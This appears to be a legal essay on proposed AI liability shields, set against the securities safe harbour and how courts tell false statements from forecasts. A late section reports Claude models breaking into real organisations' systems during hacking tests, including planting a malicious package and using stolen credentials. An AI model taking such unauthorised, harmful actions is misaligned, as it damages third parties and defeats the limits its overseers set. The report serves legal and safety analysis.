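The RISE Act does not expressly require a model card to be accurate. It also has no rule for what happens to a developer's immunity if the card contains a false claim, such as that pharmacists checked ten thousand dosing answers.

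If the false card ends the immunity, the patient can sue for negligence or defective design, whether or not her doctor read the card. If the immunity survives, she can bring only the claims that the bill preserves, and she would have to prove that the developer knew the check had never happened and that her doctor relied on the card's statement that it had.

The patient has a good argument, based on the bill's text, that the immunity ends. The bill defines a model card as a document that describes the developer's evaluation methods with a certain rigour. An account of a test that never took place does not describe those methods, so on this reading the developer has not published a model card and has not met a condition of the immunity. The bill's findings also support her argument, since they state that professionals need clear information about how these systems perform.

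The developer would argue that if any false model card ended the immunity, Congress would hardly have needed to preserve claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The patient could answer that the clause preserving those claims is still needed, because developers can also lie in brochures and sales meetings. The developer has a stronger argument based on the treatment of late updates. A developer that leaves its card out of date for a year loses its immunity only for injuries caused by the delay, so it would be strange if another developer lost its immunity for every injury because an employee had mistyped one figure.

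The exclusion for wilful misconduct may not cover the patient's main complaint, which is that the developer released an unsafe model. The bill withdraws immunity only for the "acts or omissions" that were reckless or wilful. Inventing a test is plainly wilful, but the developer may have released the model through ordinary carelessness. A court could treat the invented test and the release as a single course of conduct, or it could separate them and let her sue only over the lie.

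Courts would probably settle on a middle position, in which a known falsehood about something as important as testing ends the immunity but an innocent mistake does not. The bill does not draw that line, and the middle position does not settle how to treat careless falsehoods. Suppose pharmacists checked one thousand answers, but the developer reported ten thousand because nobody compared the model card with the records. The bill does not preserve a claim for negligent misrepresentation, so if the card still counts as a model card, nobody can sue over the mistake.

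Congress could fix most of this by adding a sentence that denies immunity if the model card contains a material statement that the developer knew, or should have known, was false. It could also specify which side must prove whether the card was accurate. Courts usually expect a party claiming immunity to show that it qualifies, but developers would contest that.

### What Illinois SB 3444 protects

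The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) concerns only "critical harms", so it would not affect the patient's claim over her bleed. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

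Suppose a group of hospitals lets an AI agent set drug pumps overnight unsupervised, and the agent gives 120 patients a serious overdose. A nurse who did the same through extreme carelessness might be guilty of a crime, so this would probably count as a critical harm. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, none of the 120 patients could recover damages from the developer under Illinois law. If the agent had injured only 99 patients, all of them could have sued the developer.

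A threshold like this makes more sense in a law that requires extra precautions against disasters than in one that removes liability, because removing liability above a threshold means the developer's position improves as the number of victims rises. Supporters might answer that a large enough disaster would bankrupt any developer, but that is a reason to cap the total it must pay, and the bill cancels the claims instead.

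Few companies would qualify, because the bill protects only those that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, defined as one that required more than 10^26 computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. A software company that adapted such a model to run hospital pumps would normally have no protection. The 120 patients could still sue that company and the hospitals, but not the developer, which is likely to be the richest of the possible defendants.

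### What SB 3444 asks in return

The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The protocol is a high-level summary of how the developer deals with the risk of critical harm. It covers testing, the thresholds at which the developer considers a risk critical, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, cybersecurity, monitoring after release, and how the developer decides that a model needs further assessment. The transparency report identifies the model and summarises both the test results and what the developer did about any risks it found.

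Neither document has to contain anything about training data, although such data is central to the basic exchange and to the RISE Act's model card. This is a serious gap for biological weapons, one of the dangers the bill covers. Whether a model can help someone make such a weapon depends partly on its training data, and a developer could meet every condition without revealing whether it had removed dangerous material from that data.

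The developer may also redact both documents as necessary to protect security, trade secrets and "proprietary information". Unlike the RISE Act, SB 3444 does not require a reason for each redaction or stop the developer from redacting secrets that are relevant to safety. Some redactions would be sensible, since a detailed account of how a model failed a weapons test could help someone reproduce the failure. But "proprietary information" could cover almost anything a company keeps to itself.

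The bill protects a developer only if it followed its protocol before releasing the model. The protection does not depend on following the protocol after release, even though the protocol must describe how the developer will monitor for harm. A developer that promised to watch for dangerous behaviour in hospitals and then cut its monitoring team would keep its shield unless patients could show that it had caused their injuries recklessly. The bill also sets no deadline for updates.

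A developer can sometimes avoid publishing anything new. The requirements do not apply if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference, in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm, between the new model and one it evaluated earlier in a similar way. This saves paperwork on minor versions, but it also lets the developer decide which versions are minor before running tests that might show otherwise.

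The bill also deems a developer that has produced a similar protocol to have complied if it agrees to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, or if it signs an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. Federal testers with access to a model can learn far more than the readers of a summary, but these routes weaken the link between protection and public disclosure. The federal agreement must allow the government to release information about its evaluations of public models, but it does not have to require the government to release any. A developer could therefore qualify for the shield without publishing the Illinois transparency report.

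A developer that uses the federal route must certify to the state's attorney general that its agreement meets the requirements. Making a materially false or misleading statement in that certificate, or omitting a material fact, violates the act. This is the bill's only express rule against false statements. It does not cover the protocol or the transparency report, and the bill states no penalty for breaking it.

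Suppose the developer states in its transparency report that the pump agent passed a test it had failed. The patients could argue, as under the RISE Act, that a false summary of results does not satisfy the requirement to summarise results. They could also argue that a developer that hid the failure and released the agent anyway was reckless. Both arguments are strong on these facts, but weaker if the developer got the result wrong through carelessness. SB 3444 also has no clause preserving claims for fraud or misrepresentation that the patients could use instead.

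### The bills beside the securities safe harbour

| | Securities safe harbour | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Companies that report to the SEC, and certain people who speak for them | Anyone who builds or modifies an AI product, or sells one under its own name | Companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model |
| Against whom | Private investors suing under federal securities law | Anyone with a civil claim, including one under state law | Anyone whose claim Illinois law governs |
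| For what | Failed forecasts | Output errors when a licensed professional uses the product | Harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage |
| What forfeits protection | Actual knowledge that the forecast was false, if the warning was inadequate | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, or a late update that causes harm | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly, or breaking the protocol before release |
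| False statements of fact | Not protected | Fraud and knowing misrepresentation claims survive | An express rule for one certificate only |

The 1995 safe harbour can protect a company from investor lawsuits over a forecast, but the SEC can still act against the company. Neither AI bill clearly preserves that kind of power for public authorities. The RISE Act grants immunity from "civil liability" without limiting it to private suits, so a developer might try to use it against a state attorney general seeking a civil penalty. SB 3444 provides that a developer "shall not be held liable", without specifying who is suing. To copy the 1995 arrangement, lawmakers would have to add that regulators can still sue.

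Plaintiffs would face fewer procedural hurdles under the AI bills than under the PSLRA, because neither bill contains a similar pleading rule or a discovery stay. If a judge found the patient's allegation of recklessness plausible, the patient could demand the developer's test records before having to prove it. Many plaintiffs might get past the immunity at the start of a case but lose because of it later. Patients would still fare better than the wording of the immunity suggests, and developers would save less on legal costs than they hoped.

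SB 3444 also might not shield a developer from claims by people injured outside Illinois. Illinois can change its own tort law, but people injured in Indiana or Missouri might sue under the law of their own states. The RISE Act avoids this problem by overriding state-law claims against an immune developer.

### Support, opposition and the fate of both bills

Lummis's office denies that the RISE Act gives AI "blanket immunity", pointing to the bill's disclosure conditions. It argues that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state standards discourage investment in professional AI. The second argument supports a national standard but does not show that it should be immunity, since a uniform federal duty of care would also end the differences between states.

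The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Lummis introduced it. It was written to take effect on December 1, 2025, but had not become law by then. Both houses are very unlikely to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when it would lapse.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Anthropic opposed it, although it also trains frontier models and could have qualified for the same protection. Developers' interests therefore differ. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may lose little from liability and gain when careless rivals have to pay. It may also worry that a disaster caused by one rival would lead to harsh rules for every developer.

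The main argument for the bill, judging by its structure, is that a developer could satisfy Illinois by working with European or federal authorities instead of writing separate documents for each state. The developer would also gain some legal certainty from safety work already under way. But large developers already publish safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, so Illinois would be giving up its residents' largest claims mostly for documents those residents can already read.

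The full Senate never voted on SB 3444. According to the bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026), the Senate assigned it to the Executive Committee and then to a panel on AI and social media. After moving the deadline several times, the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, and it has stayed there. It too will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January. Illinois has enacted a different transparency law for frontier developers, SB 315. Even if SB 3444 had passed, its protection might not have lasted, because the law would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier models.

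### The movement in Congress towards more liability

Some proposals in Congress would increase AI developers' liability rather than shield them from it. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, proposed classifying AI systems as products, which would remove one of the patient's main difficulties. Durbin argued that "opening the courtroom" would force companies to design for safety, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office. The Trump America AI Act, a Republican discussion draft, would impose a duty of care on developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

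The pressure grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Their position is hard to reconcile with a liability shield, because it relies on lawsuits in place of regulation, and a law that blocks those lawsuits would leave developers subject to neither.

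Existing law may be too weak even without a shield. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that nobody might be liable. Such conduct is one of the two kinds that Illinois's SB 3444 covers. If Weil is right, the bill would have removed civil claims where the law was already weakest.

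Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's call for new AI rules at a hearing the day before put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

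On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced a discussion draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

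Under the CLAIM Act, proof of care would no longer be a defence, so a good model card would lose much of its legal value. The patients injured by the pump agent would not need to find out what the developer had tested, but they would still have to prove that the agent caused their injuries. The patient with the bleed might not benefit, because the draft concerns harm by AI agents and her doctor used a model that only answered a question.

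The SAFE AI Act combines liability with compulsory disclosure. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19 and draft text on December 2. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

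Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself", and Maloy argued that developers should show they have done the necessary preparation before a powerful system goes into wide use. Their approach rejects the RISE Act's premise that the government must offer developers something in return for disclosure. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

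The draft would let states adopt stronger protections, as would the two other main federal bills on frontier AI, Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The RISE Act would override state claims against immune developers. If Congress enacted the SAFE AI Act, its requirements would probably overlap with those of SB 3444, which would end any protection under a law like that bill.

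None of these federal proposals has become law, and the CLAIM and SAFE AI Acts were released as discussion drafts, a stage before formal introduction. Democrats won the November elections and take control of Congress in January 2027, but they have not agreed on a single plan. Trahan has argued that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver the AI safeguards that voters want, while Beyer is still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments on his draft. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, where the RISE Act has sat since 2025, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks on the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She would normally be in line to chair the committee, and a new version of the RISE Act would probably have to pass through it. Any bill to expand liability would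 still need the signature of President Trump, who has so far resisted new AI safeguards, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

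## Telling a wrong prediction from a false statement

Suppose the dosing model's card contains three claims: pharmacists checked ten thousand of the model's answers, the developer expects dosing mistakes in fewer than one answer in ten thousand, and the developer believes the model is safe for hospitals. The first is a statement of fact, the second a forecast, and the third an opinion. Any of them could turn out wrong, but a plaintiff would need quite different evidence to attack the forecast or the opinion than to attack the statement of fact. A shield that forgives honest predictions but not falsehoods works only if courts can tell the two apart. Judges in securities cases have been drawing this distinction for decades and still disagree about the harder examples.

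### Facts, forecasts and mixtures of both

The distinction depends largely on whether someone with full access to the company's files could have checked the claim on the day it appeared. An employee could have checked what work the pharmacists had done, but not how many dosing mistakes would occur the next year. If mistakes turn out to be common, that alone does not make the forecast a misrepresentation, as the Ninth Circuit notes in the commentary to its model jury instruction.

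A forecast implies some facts about the present, such as that the speaker believes it and has a reasonable basis for it. An investor who challenges a forecast is therefore challenging what the speaker knew and thought at the time, and the outcome is only indirect evidence of that.

Companies often put a fact and a forecast in the same sentence. In *Quality Systems* (2017), executives of a medical-practice software company forecast growth while describing the current state of its sales pipeline. The Ninth Circuit held that the safe harbour protected only the forecast. It added that ordinary warnings don't protect a forecast that rests on a false description of the present, because readers would need to know that the description was false. If the dosing developer wrote "because pharmacists checked ten thousand answers, we expect very few mistakes", but no pharmacist had checked them, it would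 lose protection for the first half of the sentence and probably for the second half too.

*Wochos v. Tesla* (2021) limits this approach. Tesla had said it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, and investors alleged that its managers knew this was impossible. The same court treated "on track" as part of the forecast, because announcing a goal implies that it is achievable. A specific claim about the present, such as that a particular production line was finished, would have been a separate statement of fact. An AI developer could therefore probably say that its next model is "on track" to meet an error target without making such a statement.

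Some claims are too vague to be either wrong predictions or false statements. Courts call them puffery and assume that no sensible person relies on them. A technical term can make a claim specific enough to sue over. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) gives the example of a suit against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise. Executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". The court let investors sue over "Level 4", which has a published engineering definition, but not over "fully driverless", which it thought investors would take to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

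Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because it is harder to measure against a standard. That advice is sound for a company, but a hospital reading the statement would learn more from technical terms.

### When an opinion misleads

The developer's belief that its model is safe for hospitals falls under *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court's main decision on statements of opinion in securities law. Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. A company files this document before it sells securities to the public. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks from drug makers. Investors sued under a provision that makes a company liable for untrue statements in the document, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

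Under the Supreme Court's rule, as summarised by Morgan Lewis (2015), an opinion is an untrue statement of fact only if the speaker doesn't sincerely hold it or if it contains a false fact. The Court rejected an appeals court's view that it was enough for the opinion to be wrong. For example, "We believe the model is safe because pharmacists checked it" contains a false fact if pharmacists didn't check the model.

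The ruling also gave investors another way to sue. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, gives the example of a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. But readers know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence, so a company need not mention that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues.

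A doctor who reads that the developer believes the dosing model is safe for hospitals would assume that somebody had tested it on patients with weak kidneys. If nobody had, the opinion would mislead the doctor, even if the developer sincerely held it. One engineer's worries about the model would not be enough to make the opinion misleading.

It is harder to say how much testing the doctor should assume. Investors expect a company to have consulted lawyers before it claims to comply with the law, because companies customarily do. AI developers have fewer settled customs, and their practices change with each generation of models. A legislature could help by specifying which tests a developer must run before claiming that a model is safe.

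*Omnicare* would also help patients less under the RISE Act than it helps investors. Investors suing under the provision at issue in that case don't have to prove intent, whereas the bill preserves claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. A developer that sincerely called its model safe without testing it might have misled doctors only through carelessness, which may not be enough for either claim.

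### Sorting a developer's claims

The same distinctions apply to claims of the kinds that developers commonly make about their models.

| Claim | Kind | What would prove it false | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trained only on licensed data" | Past fact | Training records that include material no licence covered | The model repeats a passage that also appears in a licensed source |
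| "Tested for bias on 100,000 faces" | Past fact | Records of a smaller test, or of one that never compared groups | The system later misidentifies more women than men |
| "Unlikely to assist an attack" | Forecast | Messages or test results showing that the developer expected it to help attackers | One attacker gets useful help |
| "Hallucinates in under 1% of cases" | Past fact if it reports a test, otherwise partly a forecast | Test results of 1% or more, or no adequate test | A user collects ten wrong answers |

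One unlicensed book would disprove the claim "trained only on licensed data", but an outsider can rarely find one. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, and that even deliberate attempts to extract training data recover only part of it. When the same passage appears in several places, the model's output doesn't reveal which copy the developer used. Some facts, such as whether people consented to the use of their data, leave no trace in the model. "Licensed" can also be ambiguous, because a licence to display photographs may not permit training on them.

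"Tested for bias on 100,000 faces" is a claim about a test, not its result, so it could be true of a system that failed. A court might still find it misleading if the developer knew about the failure, because the claim would reassure most buyers.

The claim about attacks is the easiest to protect, because "unlikely" allows for some attacks and even a successful one doesn't contradict it. The plaintiff would need evidence of what the developer thought, or proof that it had done no testing that could support any view. If the developer had instead written that the model "refused all 500 requests for help with an attack in our tests", the plaintiff could check that against the logs.

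The hallucination rate is the hardest to classify because it doesn't specify which cases it covers. A model might give wrong answers to 0.5% of simple questions and 8% of questions about patients with several illnesses. A developer that tested only simple questions could report its result accurately and still mislead a hospital.

The size of the test matters too. A developer that claims an error rate under 1% after a test of 100 questions has too little evidence, even if it counted the errors correctly. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 37% chance of answering all 100 questions without a mistake. The developer would need about 300 correct answers in a row to say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, and that conclusion would apply only to questions like those in the test.

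### Two companies whose numbers regulators challenged

IntelliVision Technologies sold facial recognition software that manufacturers built into home security systems. It advertised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces", according to Faegre Drinker. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, alleged in December 2024 that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images. The company had also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but Quartz reports that its algorithms were not among the top 100 that a federal standards agency had tested as of December 2023.

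Counting each variant as a face would be a weak defence of "millions of faces". The advertisement referred to "datasets from around the world" and presented the number as a reason to expect no bias, but a system learns little about other people's faces from a thousand altered pictures of one man. Still, a company could try this defence, so a disclosure law needs to define what a developer must count.

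The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for claiming that its software was unbiased. It did not have to show that the software was biased, because advertising law requires a company to have support for a factual claim before making it. The absence of a proper test can therefore be enough. The company settled without a trial, and the FTC finalised an order that forbids it from misrepresenting the software's accuracy. A shield that preserved only lawsuits over knowingly false statements would, at least against private plaintiffs, protect a developer that had never checked whether its statements were true.

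In September 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over error rates. Pieces, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed that if it advertised such figures it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them.

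That remedy suits the problem, because neither side could have settled the dispute without knowing what made a hallucination "severe". How Pieces arrived at so small a number also matters. By the arithmetic used above, a company that relied on counting alone would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one severe error to support a rate below one in 100,000. It could reach the figure with fewer checks by estimating how many errors hospital staff would catch, but then the rate would describe the software and the staff together, which a hospital planning to rely on the software with less supervision would need to know.

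Neither settlement proves what the company did, because no court decided the facts. But both regulators focused on claims about the present and past, and neither had to argue that a wrong output was itself a misrepresentation.

### Why protecting outputs is a larger grant

The securities safe harbour protects speech about a product, while the AI bills protect what the product does. The term "predictive error" can blur this distinction, partly because a language model generates text by predicting one piece at a time. But generating text this way doesn't make the dose the model recommended a forecast in the legal sense. The doctor asked what to prescribe, and the model didn't present its answer as something that future events would prove right or wrong.

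The main reasons for protecting forecasts don't apply well to harm caused by AI models. Investors can discount a prediction when they read it, and a warning helps them decide by how much. An unconscious patient who is given an overdose can't protect herself this way, and she may not know that anyone used a model. Congress worried in 1995 that lawsuits would discourage companies from publishing forecasts, but her suit wouldn't have that effect because it would be about a product the developer sold.

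A shield for a company's forecasts would cover far fewer statements than a shield for its model's output errors. A company may publish a few dozen forecasts a year, which its lawyers can read in advance, while a widely used model can produce millions of answers in a day.

Developers' best argument is probably that nobody could check millions of answers before they reach users, so it seems unfair to treat each one as if the company had written it. But under negligence law, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care in designing, testing and supervising the product. The same standard applies to manufacturers that cannot inspect how customers use every item they sell. The difficulty of checking answers is a good reason to make a patient prove carelessness, but a much weaker reason to block the claim once the patient has proved it.

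*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia state court case, shows how existing law can protect a developer from liability for a wrong answer. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with that lawsuit. He sued OpenAI for defamation, and the judge ruled for the company without a trial.

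The judge counted warnings in OpenAI's favour both on whether a reader would have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact and on whether OpenAI was at fault. ChatGPT had told Riehl during the conversation that it could not open the link he gave it, and OpenAI warned users that the system could produce false information. Riehl also had other material about the lawsuit and soon established that the accusation was untrue. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. On fault, she treated the warnings and OpenAI's work to reduce errors as evidence of care. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

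This resembles the warning route in the securities safe harbour, but the judge looked at what one reader knew and did, and didn't treat publishing a warning as enough. A doctor who had seen the model give the correct dose a hundred times, and had no other source to hand, would be a much more sympathetic reader than Riehl. Defamation also depends on what readers believe, whereas a patient with a bleed has been hurt whether or not a reasonable doctor would have trusted the answer. *Walters* is a single trial court's decision, so other courts need not follow it. Even so, the court gave OpenAI credit for its warnings without a liability shield, in a case where the warnings had plainly worked.

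### How little a training-data statement can reveal

Any shield that depends on disclosure also has to deal with statements that are true but give almost no information. California already has this problem with AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces the twelve topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a general range), whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them.

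The bill originally called for a "description of each dataset". According to Haas (2025), in *Scouting the battlefield*, legislators changed this after accepting that a developer's choice of datasets might be a trade secret. They did not define "high-level", a term in the revised wording. Haas asks whether a developer that bought its data through a broker could satisfy the law by naming the broker, which would tell the public almost nothing about the data.

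OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which AI systems generate. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens" (small units of content). They include data that "may be protected by copyright" and may also contain personal information.

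A plaintiff would struggle to prove much of this false. A statement that the data "may" include copyrighted material is accurate whether a tenth of the data is copyrighted or nearly all of it. The dates are easier to check but still need interpretation. OpenAI writes that it first used its datasets for development in 2021, but it released GPT-3 in 2020, so the date makes sense only if it refers to the newer systems that the law covers.

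Other developers' disclosures vary in detail. Anthropic's summary follows the law's list item by item and mentions a web crawler, according to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names specific datasets. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes its sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", which would fit almost any language model. Shen and colleagues judged Anthropic's disclosure more detailed than Google's or OpenAI's, but found none of the three specific enough to guarantee protection for personal data or copyright.

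Developers can be more specific when a law requires it. In September 2026, under European rules, OpenAI published a separate document for a single model. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of data used to train that model.

If a liability shield accepted a Californian summary as its entry condition, a developer could gain protection with statements that nobody could prove false, and the exception for misrepresentation would rarely apply. A developer that says it "trained only on licensed data" can be sued if one contract is missing. Any competent lawyer would instead choose "Our sources include licensed data," which is safe as long as the developer has one contract.

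Vague summaries still have some use. Pao and colleagues expect plaintiffs and regulators to compare the summaries with a company's other claims. If a developer has posted that its data may include personal information, it can't safely advertise a model that contains none.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, objected even to these summaries and sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and was too vague to follow. The day after suing, it posted a limited summary.

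On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), he found xAI's account of its trade secrets too general because the company never alleged that its datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. He was not persuaded that the word "dataset" was too vague, since xAI used it throughout its complaint. He thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely than other speech, and he did not accept that they were useless to consumers. *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (MLex, 2026) reports that he also wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning.

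xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had published no decision by November 28. Developers must still post their summaries in the meantime, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling either way would leave the main constitutional questions open.

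Popular AI reports that California's lawyers, in defending the law, describe it as requiring only high-level descriptions and argue that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to publish. The more the state relies on this defence, the more it may struggle to demand the names of datasets later.

A voluntary shield would avoid part of the dispute, because a developer that wanted to keep its data secret could decline the protection. Courts sometimes stop governments from attaching unconstitutional conditions to a benefit, so making disclosure voluntary might not end the dispute. But legislators would have more freedom to ask for detail in exchange for protection than California had when it required disclosure from everyone.

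### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

A series of incidents disclosed in 2026 involved most of these kinds of statement. Anthropic was testing its Claude models on hacking exercises that an outside partner built. Each exercise gave the model a fictional scenario and secret information to retrieve. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic reported three incidents in July and a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

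The claim that the models had no internet access was a statement of present fact, and it was false. No outsider could have sued over it as a misrepresentation, because only the models received it. If a developer had repeated in a model card that it ran its hacking tests without an internet connection, network records would prove the statement false but not a lie, because the developer had made a mistake. A shield that ended only for knowing falsehoods would still protect the developer, even if a simple check of the connection would have revealed the problem.

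Anthropic's count of the incidents covered only those its search had found. In July it searched roughly 141,000 test records and found three incidents. The search missed some records, and a fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic's statement that it had found three incidents was true when published, but it would have been false to say that only three had occurred. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

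In its July report, Anthropic also described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. This was an opinion about the cause, based largely on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew it in September, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims about the models' beliefs. When its researchers replayed the record of the most serious case and made it clearer that the target was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

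Under *Omnicare*, the July explanation would not be a misrepresentation just because it was wrong about the cause. A court would ask whether Anthropic believed it and whether readers could tell how limited the inquiry had been. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said that it reflected the company's current understanding and might change, which would help Anthropic's defense. A plaintiff would reply that this general reservation was not enough, and that Anthropic should have told readers that the explanation rested mainly on what the models had written about themselves.

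The September assessment also contains a forecast. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. One break-in by a customer's model next year would not prove that false. A plaintiff would look for evidence that Anthropic doubted the forecast or had left out results that undermined it. Some unfavourable results are already public. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it is uncertain how well these rates predict behaviour outside the test. Publishing them makes the forecast easier to defend because readers can judge it against the results.

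The distinction between a wrong prediction and a false statement would matter little to the organisations that the models attacked. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. That company wasn't relying on anything Anthropic had published, so a shield for failed forecasts would leave it free to sue over the break-in. A broad shield for output errors could end its claim. The RISE Act and SB 3444 would probably not have ended it, but only because the RISE Act requires a licensed professional to be using the model to serve a client, and SB 3444 requires damage on a catastrophic scale.

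## What the safe harbour did to company disclosure

Congress hoped that companies would publish more forecasts if they were less likely to be sued over ones that proved wrong. The RISE Act's sponsors have a similar hope for model cards. Almost thirty years of research has produced fairly good evidence that companies disclosed more, but much weaker evidence that investors learned more.

### Forecasts in the first years

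In April 1997, sixteen months after the act took effect, the SEC's staff told President Clinton that companies had been reluctant to publish significantly more forward-looking information than before. The staff based this judgement on conversations with corporate officers and companies' outside lawyers and on the agency's routine reviews of filings, rather than on a count of disclosures.

Companies most often explained that they were waiting to see how courts would read the new law, and that investors could still sue them in state courts, where the law might not protect them. Some said a complete list of warnings would be cumbersome and would dilute the rest of what they told investors. Others feared enforcement by the SEC, or a loss of credibility if a forecast proved wrong. Legislators addressed the problem of state courts in 1998, but they can't do much about credibility. A developer that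 predicts one dosing mistake in ten thousand answers and makes one in a hundred will lose hospital customers whether or not anyone can sue. Some developers would therefore decline to make forecasts under any shield.

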